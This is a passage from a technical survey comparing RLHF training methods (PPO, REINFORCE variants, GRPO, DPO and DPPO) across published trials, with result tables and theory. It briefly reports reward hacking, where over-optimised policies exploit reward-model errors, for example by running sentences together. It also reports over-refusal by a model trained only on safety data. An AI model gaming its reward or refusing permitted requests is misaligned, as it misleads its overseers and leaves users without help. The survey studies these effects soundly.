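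Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with five alternatives on two datasets, TL;DR (the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had used) and HH (the conversations from the ablations). They trained Pythia-6.9B on both and Llama-7B on HH. GPT-4 compared each model's responses to 1,000 test prompts with the human-written summaries in TL;DR or the preferred responses in HH. The last column gives the average response length of the Llama models.

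| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens, HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 61 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 59 |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62 |
| RAFT, two samples | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 53 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47 |
| REINFORCE, value model as baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39 |
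| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 17 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104 |

Every version of REINFORCE beat PPO in all three settings. A moving average of past rewards also worked at least as well as a trained value model, though it takes almost no compute.

The results against DPO are less one-sided. RLOO beat DPO in all three settings, but REINFORCE with one sample per prompt, the simplest form of policy-gradient ascent, did so only on TL;DR. On HH, it trailed DPO by 1.1 points with Pythia, well within the margin of error, and by 6.6 points with Llama. RLOO's advantage came with more data, since it generates two or four times as many responses in the same number of training steps.

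RAFT is simpler than either method. It samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model to imitate it. With four samples, it also beat DPO in every setting, by 1.4 to 6.6 points. Much of RLOO's lead over DPO may therefore come from fresh samples and a reward model rather than from the REINFORCE gradient.

RLOO still made better use of its samples than RAFT did, because it also learns from the worse responses. It was also more robust to errors in the reward. Adding random noise to the reward model's scores lowered RAFT's reward much more than RLOO's, since noise can easily change which response ranks first.

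### How strong was the PPO baseline?

PPO's responses on HH averaged 17 tokens, barely a sentence. GPT-4 was judging which response was more helpful, so such short answers were likely to lose. Among the Llama models, the win rate rose steadily with length, from PPO's 17 tokens to RLOO's 61. Better training may have produced the longer answers, but GPT-4 may also have rewarded length itself. DPO's answers were much longer than any others, which could have helped it against single-sample REINFORCE.

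A PPO run that ends with one-sentence replies has probably gone wrong, and other groups got much better results with the algorithm. In March 2024, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues published *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a careful reproduction of OpenAI's work on TL;DR. They documented more than 20 details that affect the outcome, such as giving a fixed score of −1 to any summary that did not end properly. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, compared with 67.6% for Cohere's PPO model of the same size. They used $\lambda = 0.95$ and kept the clip.

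Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4, and their runs were about three times as long. Even so, a gap of 12 points suggests that Cohere's PPO performed well below what the algorithm could achieve.

In June 2024 the AI company Hugging Face added RLOO to its training library and provided a closer comparison. Its post *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) describes runs that started from the SFT and reward models of that PPO reproduction. With two samples per prompt, RLOO reached 78.7% on TL;DR with GPT-4 as judge, slightly above Cohere's best result. The post describes RLOO as competitive with PPO, not better.

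RLOO more clearly saved memory and time, using 50 to 70% less GPU memory than PPO and running two to three times as fast. Dropping the value model saves more memory than dropping an untrained model of the same size, because a trained model needs memory for its gradients and the optimiser's running statistics as well as its parameters.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, a later Google benchmark by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), describes Cohere's search over settings as somewhat limited but also places REINFORCE with a baseline among the best methods. On summarisation, then, there is good evidence that REINFORCE can match PPO with fewer computing resources, but the evidence that it produces better models is weak because it depends on a poor PPO run.

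Cohere's study also did not test for over-optimisation, where the learned reward rises while true quality falls. The team reported the checkpoint that scored highest on the reward model used in training. Huang and colleagues showed that this rule can fail badly. Two of their 1-billion-parameter PPO runs scored higher on the RLHF objective than the others, at KL divergences of about 50 and 85. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, because the models had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. Cohere's win rates came from a separate judge, so they would have shown a collapse this severe, but milder over-optimisation could have affected some methods more than others.

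### GRPO and its corrections

GRPO, from the same month as Cohere's paper, also drops the value model but keeps PPO's clip. For a group of $G$ responses, its clipped objective is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

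Dividing by $s$ discards the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose four responses to one prompt have rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and four responses to another have rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51. Both groups get advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. A gap of 0.01 between two reward-model scores is probably noise, but GRPO pushes the policy as hard as it does for a gap of 1.

The division also changes the balance between reward and KL. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty as a separate loss term and doesn't divide it by $s$. Dividing only the reward changes the update's direction in the same way as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. In the example, $s$ is 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.005 for the second, so the penalty is effectively 100 times weaker on the second, where there is the least to gain from moving away from the reference model.

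Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, prove that the rescaled advantage is biased, because a response's own reward affects the $s$ by which its advantage is divided. They also say that advantages explode when a group's rewards are close together, which overstates the problem. Dividing by $s$ scales small differences up to a normal size, but it can never produce an advantage larger than $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 1.73 for a group of four.

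Dividing by $|y_i|$ causes a different distortion. Each token in a bad 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the penalty of one in a bad 100-token response, so training does less to discourage long bad responses. *DISPO* (Karaman, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes how DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, corrects this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight. DAPO also skips groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and raises the upper clipping limit so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more. Many later versions of GRPO also leave out the division by $s$, which makes the advantage the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

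### REINFORCE++

REINFORCE++ goes back to one response per prompt. It includes the KL penalty in the reward, then subtracts the mean of the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Because the reward and the KL penalty are divided by the same number for every prompt, the balance between them stays the same across prompts. But the baseline is cruder, because it ignores differences between prompts, as Williams's moving average does.

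The name REINFORCE++ is slightly misleading, because the method keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping. It is closer to PPO without a value model than to the original REINFORCE of 1992.

Hu and colleagues tested it in RLHF with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs, and 20,000 prompts. They scored the results on Chat-Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. ReMax, one of the alternatives, has the model generate a response by always picking the most probable token, and uses that response's reward as the baseline.

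| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 for the baseline | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

The scores are close, and there was no PPO run to compare them with. The KL divergence differed more clearly, rising much faster under GRPO than under REINFORCE++ for a similar final score. GRPO's weaker effective penalty on some prompts could be one reason, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

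For harder tasks, the team recommends a version that samples several responses, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation of the batch. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. This version averaged 24.1% on competition problems, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. The margins are small, but PPO's last place is further evidence against using a value model, because these problems have intermediate steps that such a model could in principle learn to judge.

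### Where a value model could still help

Group baselines need several responses from the same starting point, whereas a value model needs only one attempt at each task. Collecting several responses is easy for a chat prompt, but an agent working on a live service changes its surroundings. De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) argue in *Follow the Winners* that repeating the same situation many times is often impractical.

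Sampling responses in groups also causes delays. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO cannot compute any advantage until the slowest response in the group has finished, and by then the others may be out of date.

REINFORCE++ can also avoid these problems without a value model, since it can use single responses. De Vries and colleagues found REINFORCE++ less stable than their own method, which stores past attempts and imitates those that score best in small random comparisons. Their method uses neither a value model nor groups, and it matched PPO and GRPO on a puzzle game and a search task, both agent tasks with checkable outcomes. No strong case for the value model has yet appeared in RLHF on single responses.

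### Stale samples and long responses

Clipping is easier to justify than the value model, because the conditions in which Cohere found clipping unnecessary have become less common. Cohere's runs took two gradient steps per batch on responses mostly under 100 tokens. Training for reasoning can involve responses of 8,000 tokens or more, and waiting for the longest response leaves expensive hardware idle. *DORA* (2026) describes the usual remedy, asynchronous training, in which the system keeps generating responses while updating the policy. Some samples then come from older versions of the policy, so the system limits their *staleness*, the number of versions they lag behind.

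A stale sample needs a probability ratio to correct for the change in the policy, and long responses make this ratio unreliable. Suppose each token's log probability has drifted at random by about 0.01. Over 50 tokens the drifts add up to about 0.07, so the ratio for the whole response is typically within 7% of 1. Over 8,000 tokens they add up to about 0.9, and ratios of 2.4 or 0.4 are common.

A few responses can then dominate a batch. Researchers measure this with the *effective sample size*, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has a weight of 10 and the others have weights of 1, it falls to 1.6. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a collapse in this number reliably predicted when REINFORCE and GRPO would become noisy on stale samples. They lowered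 the learning rate as the effective sample size fell and used a baseline designed for stale data. Training then stayed stable without a value model, even with samples 128 steps old.

PPO's clip alone does not solve the problem of stale samples. *GAC* (2026) trained models with GRPO, which includes the clip, and found that performance fell steadily as staleness increased, with training collapsing completely at a staleness of 32. At 16, two methods designed for old samples scored 4 to 5 points below ordinary GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The paper's own method, which controls how successive gradients line up, came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO.

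*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists several of the many other limits researchers have proposed. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, adjusts it for length so that small drifts don't add up, and then clips it. M2PO ignores the tokens with the most extreme ratios until the rest are acceptably uniform. CISPO caps each token's ratio but keeps the token's contribution to the gradient, which PPO's clip removes.

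CISPO is a form of REINFORCE with capped weights. Karaman and colleagues compared it on mathematics with DAPO, which uses PPO-style clipping, and with plain REINFORCE. Plain REINFORCE learned quickly and then collapsed, while DAPO was stable but slow. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, CISPO scored 55.4% and DAPO scored 50.2%. Their own method, which uses separate caps for correct and incorrect answers, reached 61.0%. Policy-gradient methods seem to need some limit on their updates when responses are long, but PPO's clip is not the best one available.

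### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even new samples can differ slightly from what the model being trained would produce. In 2024, Hugging Face noticed that its models assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens during generation and training because of rounding in a 16-bit number format. In its example, the ratio of the two probabilities should have been exactly 1 for every token, but the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.05.

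Rounding errors mattered more for RLOO than for PPO because Hugging Face's version of RLOO clipped the ratio of the whole response. If the errors are independent, they add up to about 0.36 in the log ratio of a 53-token summary, which is well outside a clip range of 0.2. Clipping removed about 3% of each batch in PPO and 20 to 40% in RLOO. Taking more gradient steps per batch hardly changed these shares, so rounding caused most of the clipping. This supports Cohere's view that the policy moved very little between batches.

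The mismatch is more serious in long reasoning runs, which usually generate text with separate, faster software. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such runs need a *trust region*, a limit on how far an update may move the policy from the one that generated the data. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a sound method should approach 100%. Each batch of 512 responses supplied four gradient steps, and the context limit was 8,000 tokens.

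Policy-gradient methods without a trust region collapsed, even at the very low learning rates normal in fine-tuning. A version with PPO's clip that measured the ratio from probabilities recomputed by the training software also collapsed. Methods that measured the policy's change from the probabilities used in sampling, and limited it differently from PPO, stayed stable and came close to a perfect score.

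The team then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent the collapse, and found it was enough to block updates on low-scoring responses where a token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates. Because such a small share of updates can ruin a run, Cohere's observation that PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss is weak evidence that clipping is unnecessary. Cohere has stronger evidence from removing the clip, which caused no problems.

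Response length may explain much of the difference between the two results. Qi and colleagues prove a bound on how much error the policy-gradient estimate can introduce into an update. For a given change per token, the bound grows with $T(T-1)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so it is about 18,000 times larger for 8,000 tokens than for 60. Real errors will grow more slowly than this worst case, but the bound suggests that a method that is safe for short summaries can be unsafe for long chains of reasoning.

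### A different trust region, tested in RLHF

Qi and colleagues also argue that PPO's clip limits the wrong quantity. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks any further increase, though the probability has risen by less than 0.01. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual limit, though almost a fifth of the total probability has moved to other tokens. Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), limits the change in probability instead of the ratio. With a threshold of 0.15, it would allow the first change to continue and stop the second.

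They tested DPPO in RLHF as well as on mathematics. They trained Gemma-2-9B-It on UltraFeedback prompts and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HH prompts, with a learned reward model, and compared DPPO with GRPO. DPPO raised the reward faster and further in both cases. As an outside check, they trained the Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for answer length.

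| Model | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 59.4% | 69.4% |
| After GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% |
| After DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% |

Both methods made the answers much shorter, by 44% for GRPO and 36% for DPPO, so the gains did not come from length.

The table shows the models after 150 training steps. By step 450, DPPO's learned reward had risen from 51 to 70 and GRPO's from 37 to 45, but the later models did worse on AlpacaEval. They were exploiting errors in the reward model, so a faster optimiser mainly reached the useful stopping point sooner. Because GRPO's reward rose more slowly, comparing the methods at the same step can't show which would have produced the better model if each had been stopped at its best point.

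The experiment shows that the form of the trust region can matter in RLHF. It doesn't show that RLHF needs one, because GRPO and DPPO both limit their updates and the team did not test a run without a limit. For preference rewards on short responses, Cohere's runs without the clip remain more direct evidence, and they favour leaving it out.

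## Trials of offline DPO against PPO and REINFORCE, 2024 to 2026

In most controlled trials, PPO and REINFORCE have produced better models than DPO trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. PPO's lead is usually small in chat and larger in programming, and changing the training data can matter more than changing the method. Most of the evidence comes from three studies from 2024. At that time, DPO often gave the best results on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO.

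### Small gaps in chat and summaries

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the HH conversations with DPO and with PPO, then scored the results with a public reward model not used in training. The SFT model scored 0.53, DPO 0.61 and PPO 0.72. GPT-4 also compared the DPO and PPO models' answers to 100 test queries, judging each pair once in each order. The team counted a tie when the two judgments disagreed. GPT-4 picked PPO's answer on 42 queries and DPO's on 30. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%.

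With only 100 queries, a split of 42 to 30 could easily arise by chance. When GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the ones people had preferred in the dataset, PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an even smaller gap in a broader trial, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Starting from the 13-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 2, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO on each of five datasets. PPO used prompts from the same dataset and a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO's average score was higher for every dataset, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. On instruction following, PPO led by only 0.1 points, although it led by 3.4 on AlpacaEval 2, one of the tests in that category.

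The earlier comparisons on summarizing Reddit posts had mixed results, with DPO narrowly beating PPO in the original DPO paper and narrowly losing to it in Cohere's trial.

### Larger gaps in programming

Results on the five datasets in the trial by Ivison and colleagues show where PPO had an advantage. Before preference training, the model averaged 56.8 overall and 45.1 on coding.

| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
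|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning. More than half of the coding gap came from DPO lowering the model's average coding score from 45.1 to 43.5, while PPO raised it to 46.4. Nectar, a dataset of AI-generated comparisons, accounts for much of the difference in both categories. DPO led by 2.5 points on truthfulness.

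The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems when the prompt contained no worked examples. This may explain part of their lead in reasoning.

Xu and colleagues found a much wider gap on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. A model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, and the public tests narrow these down to 10. The score is the share of problems that at least one of the 10 solves. Code Llama 34B scored 15.2% after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After one pass of DPO over correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it scored 0% and produced meaningless fragments of code.

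A score of zero shows that DPO can fail badly, but something had clearly gone wrong in that run, so it is a poor measure of the usual gap. PPO also had nearly perfect feedback during training, with a reward of 10 when its own programs passed the test cases and 0 when they failed. DPO had no such feedback on its own programs. In ordinary RLHF, both methods depend on the same imperfect preference labels.

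PPO also needed considerable tuning to do well on code. Xu and colleagues added three techniques in turn. They started with advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard mean and spread. They then enlarged the batch, which had only 64 responses in the basic version. Finally, they let the reference model slowly follow the policy, as a moving average of the policy's parameters. The table gives results on HH, on the introductory problems of the coding benchmark APPS, and on CodeContests with a simpler scoring rule that allows 1,000 attempts.

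| Training | HH reward | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The three techniques barely affected chat results, but on code, PPO made the model worse without them and better with them. Updating the reference model also changes the objective. DPO's loss assumes a fixed reference model, while this version of PPO penalizes the model for moving away from a reference that changes during training.

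### A large lead for REINFORCE

The third study of 2024, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues), included all three methods. Training started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and used 6,766 human preference pairs. The version of REINFORCE was RLOO with four responses per prompt. The study also included a DPO variant that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the labeller's preference, rated from 1 to 3.

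GPT-4 Turbo judged all three tests below. AlpacaEval 2.0 has mostly simple requests, and the table gives its length-adjusted win rate. Arena Hard has 500 difficult user queries, more than half of them about code. Length is the mean number of characters in an MT-Bench response.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% | 1,729 |
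| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% | 1,502 |
| DPO, weighted by strength | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8% | 58.6% | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0% | 2,200 |

PPO again beat DPO by a modest margin. On Arena Hard, where each score had a margin of error of nearly three points, neither method clearly changed the model's performance. REINFORCE scored far above both, even on the simple requests in AlpacaEval, so the rule that gaps are small in chat holds better for PPO than for REINFORCE.

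The reinforcement learning methods had an advantage over DPO because their reward model had learned from separate helpfulness ratings as well as the preference pairs, while DPO used only the pairs. PPO and REINFORCE shared that reward model, so it cannot explain why REINFORCE beat PPO. Wang and colleagues suspect errors in PPO's value model, as Cohere's team had. But REINFORCE also sampled four times as many responses per training step, so the trial does not isolate the value model's effect.

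### Data effects and algorithm effects

Ivison and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of the method from that of the data. They ran DPO on 14 datasets and got average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. Dataset size explained little of the difference, since 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer gave 58.0 and 158,530 from HH gave 58.1. The quality of the labels mattered more. UltraFeedback has an overall rating for each response and separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Choosing the preferred responses by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall one raised the score from 60.3 to 61.0, the same gain of 0.7 points that replacing DPO with PPO gave on average.

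Better reward models did not reliably produce better policies with PPO. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 53% to 58%, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on a wider mix of data improved its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, yet PPO's average fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6.

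Targeted prompts helped PPO when the goal was to improve one skill. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62%. DPO cannot use such prompts until someone supplies and compares responses to them. Adding mathematics and coding prompts did not improve general performance. In a run that started from Llama 3 8B, it lowered PPO's average score from 65.8 to 58.9, below DPO's 64.1.

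In another trial, the choice of method mattered more than the mix of prompts. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which, like RAFT, imitates only the model's correct answers. Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a counting task, with a program to check the answers. GRPO scored higher by 8.4 to 10.9 points, depending on the prompts. Mixing easy and hard prompts improved rejection sampling by 3.7 points but had no clear effect on GRPO.

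| Trial and measure | Effect of changing the data | Effect of changing the method |
|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, average score | 6.3 points between the worst and best of five datasets | 0.7 points, DPO to PPO |
| Xu and colleagues, chat reward | 0.07 for DPO and 0.12 for PPO, from one part of HH to all of it | 0.06 on that part and about 0.1 on all of HH, DPO to PPO |
| Wang and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.8 points for DPO, from ratings to direct comparisons | 3.4 points, DPO to PPO; 17.2 points, DPO to REINFORCE |
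| Chaudhry, counting test | 3.7 points for rejection sampling, from easy to mixed prompts | 8.4 to 10.9 points, rejection sampling to GRPO |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a range across five datasets will usually be larger than the effect of a single change. Still, switching from DPO to PPO did not clearly matter more than the data in any of these trials. The two larger method effects, in the last two rows, both involve methods that compare several fresh responses to the same prompt.

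### Length and safety behind the scores

REINFORCE's answers in the NVIDIA trial were 46% longer than DPO's and 27% longer than those of the starting model. Arena Hard does not correct for length, so some of the 85% may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers. REINFORCE still led DPO by 17 points on AlpacaEval, which does correct for length. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics changed by less than a point, and coding improved by three. Wang and colleagues add that GPT-4 Turbo may be too weak a judge to assess answers from models that rival or surpass it.

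Training can also improve a model's chat scores while making it less safe. In the trial by Ivison and colleagues, training on the 2023 Chatbot Arena data raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to about 50 with both PPO and DPO. The safety score, which measures toxic output and appropriate refusals, fell from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. The volunteers who supplied the data seem to have preferred less safe answers. PPO's average safety lead of 2.3 points across the five datasets came entirely from this one, as DPO led by an average of 0.2 points on the other four.

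A safety score can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The preferred response was the more helpful one when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. When both methods started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, the PPO model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and the DPO model 55.4%. The researchers then changed DPO's starting model and data step by step. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators had released.

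| DPO training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original starting model, all pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Extra SFT on safe responses first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs where both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |

The paper's main comparison is between the final version of DPO, which is the safest, and a PPO model with a helpfulness score of 1.69. This makes DPO look safe but unhelpful. The previous version was more helpful than that PPO model but much less safe. PPO showed the same trade-off. When the team removed both kinds of pair from PPO's data, its helpfulness fell to −8.04 and it often refused to answer, because refusal is always a good answer when a model has only safety to learn from.

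### Over-optimisation under both methods

Over-optimisation is hard to measure with people as judges, because it takes a great many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model. They used its labels to train a second reward model, optimised a policy against that one, and watched the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

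$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d) \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain rises, peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. The second distance is $e$ times the first, so the KL divergence there is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large. If quality peaks at a divergence of 10, the policy is no better than the reference model by 74.

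DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO's, a squared loss called IPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, and the hinge loss of Sequence Likelihood Calibration, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

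With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When $\beta$ was low, models performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little sign of it with IPO. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

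In practice, it is hard to know when to stop DPO training. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the win rate and either the training loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. A model's summaries can therefore get worse while its training statistics still look good, and only an outside judge can detect the decline. Length was part of the problem, especially for smaller models, but penalising it did not prevent over-optimisation.

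An outside judge can also fail to detect over-optimisation. Ivison and colleagues extended their best PPO run from one pass over the prompts to three. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but accuracy on GSM8K peaked after the first pass, and performance on IFEval, which tests exact instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked halfway through that pass. Weakening the KL penalty similarly raised scores on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered them in mathematics. As with Zephyr, GPT-4 had both labelled the training data and judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers, so a policy overfitted to GPT-4's preferences would still have scored highly.

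The larger reward model was more robust to a weak KL penalty, which suggests that a better reward model can delay over-optimisation in reinforcement learning. These experiments do not show whether DPO or PPO over-optimises sooner, because neither study compared the two at equal KL divergence.

### Tuning effort

A team that favours one method may tune it harder than the others. This objection applies most strongly to Xu and colleagues. They gave PPO three additional techniques, then chose its best checkpoint on validation data. For DPO they used a single learning rate of $10^{-6}$, twice the usual value, and varied the batch size and $\beta$, though changing $\beta$ hardly affected the results on HH. They don't report trying a lower learning rate after the CodeContests run failed, although that had been the key to making DPO work in 2023.

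The other two studies of 2024 report wider searches for DPO. In pilot runs on HH and UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and four strengths of the KL penalty and several batch arrangements for PPO. They then kept each method's settings fixed for all the datasets. This trial had the most even tuning of the three and the smallest gap.

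Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of settings for PPO, 8 for REINFORCE and 6 for DPO. PPO got more because it was more sensitive to its settings, yet it still scored far below REINFORCE. REINFORCE and DPO got a similar number, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The team used MT-Bench to select checkpoints, which makes the scores on that test less reliable than those on the other two.

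Later work has used stricter procedures. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) selects the settings for both DPO and PPO by win rate against the SFT model on held-out prompts, without using the AlpacaEval scores it reports. Chaudhry registered hypotheses before training and deliberately favoured rejection sampling, the expected loser, by searching for its settings over 27 runs while using another team's published settings for GRPO unchanged. GRPO still won, which is good evidence for a real advantage, though on one artificial task and with three runs per condition.

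None of these trials gave the methods equal computing time. Ivison and colleagues needed 9 hours to run DPO on UltraFeedback, but three days to run PPO and another 10 hours for its reward model. In the NVIDIA trial, DPO used 16 node-hours and REINFORCE used 64, plus 32 for the reward model. A team with a fixed budget could spend what it saves by using DPO on better preference data, which improved results more than switching from DPO to PPO in several of these trials.

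### Trials of 2025 and 2026

More recent trials support an advantage for reinforcement learning in mathematics, but suggest that rankings may change with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares DPO with 20 variants of its loss under identical conditions, in 100 runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, no variant was significantly better than ordinary DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. SGRPO, a form of GRPO, scored 8.9 points higher than DPO at that size, but the order of the methods changed between models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The 2024 trials each compared the methods at only one or two sizes per task, so their rankings may not hold at other sizes.

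The gap may also depend on whether offline training uses a separate preference model. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, asked why DPO improves when it is repeated with newly sampled responses. Controlled experiments suggested that a key reason is the separate preference model that labels those responses. Zhang then trained such a model first and trained the policy offline on its predicted preference probabilities. This method beat other offline methods and came close to repeated DPO in 42% less training time. If this holds more widely, some of the lead that PPO and REINFORCE had in 2024 came from their reward models rather than their fresh samples or gradients.

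## Why the methods should agree in theory and where agreement breaks

PPO and REINFORCE beat offline DPO in most of the trials. Yet under certain assumptions, DPO and two-stage RLHF (a reward model first, then reinforcement learning) provably return the same policy when they learn from the same preference pairs. Real training does not meet those assumptions, and researchers disagree about which of them matters most.

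### The equivalence theorem

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that DPO and two-stage RLHF give the same policy if four assumptions hold:

- The reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express the same functions, apart from a constant for each prompt.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- The network can represent the policy that minimises DPO's loss over all possible policies.
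- Only one solution fits the pairs best.

The proof has two steps. Reward-model training and DPO minimise the same logistic loss, so if they can express the same functions, they find the same one. The fitted reward $\hat r$ is then DPO's implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The second step puts this reward into the formula for the best policy:

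$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \frac{e^{c(x)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)$$

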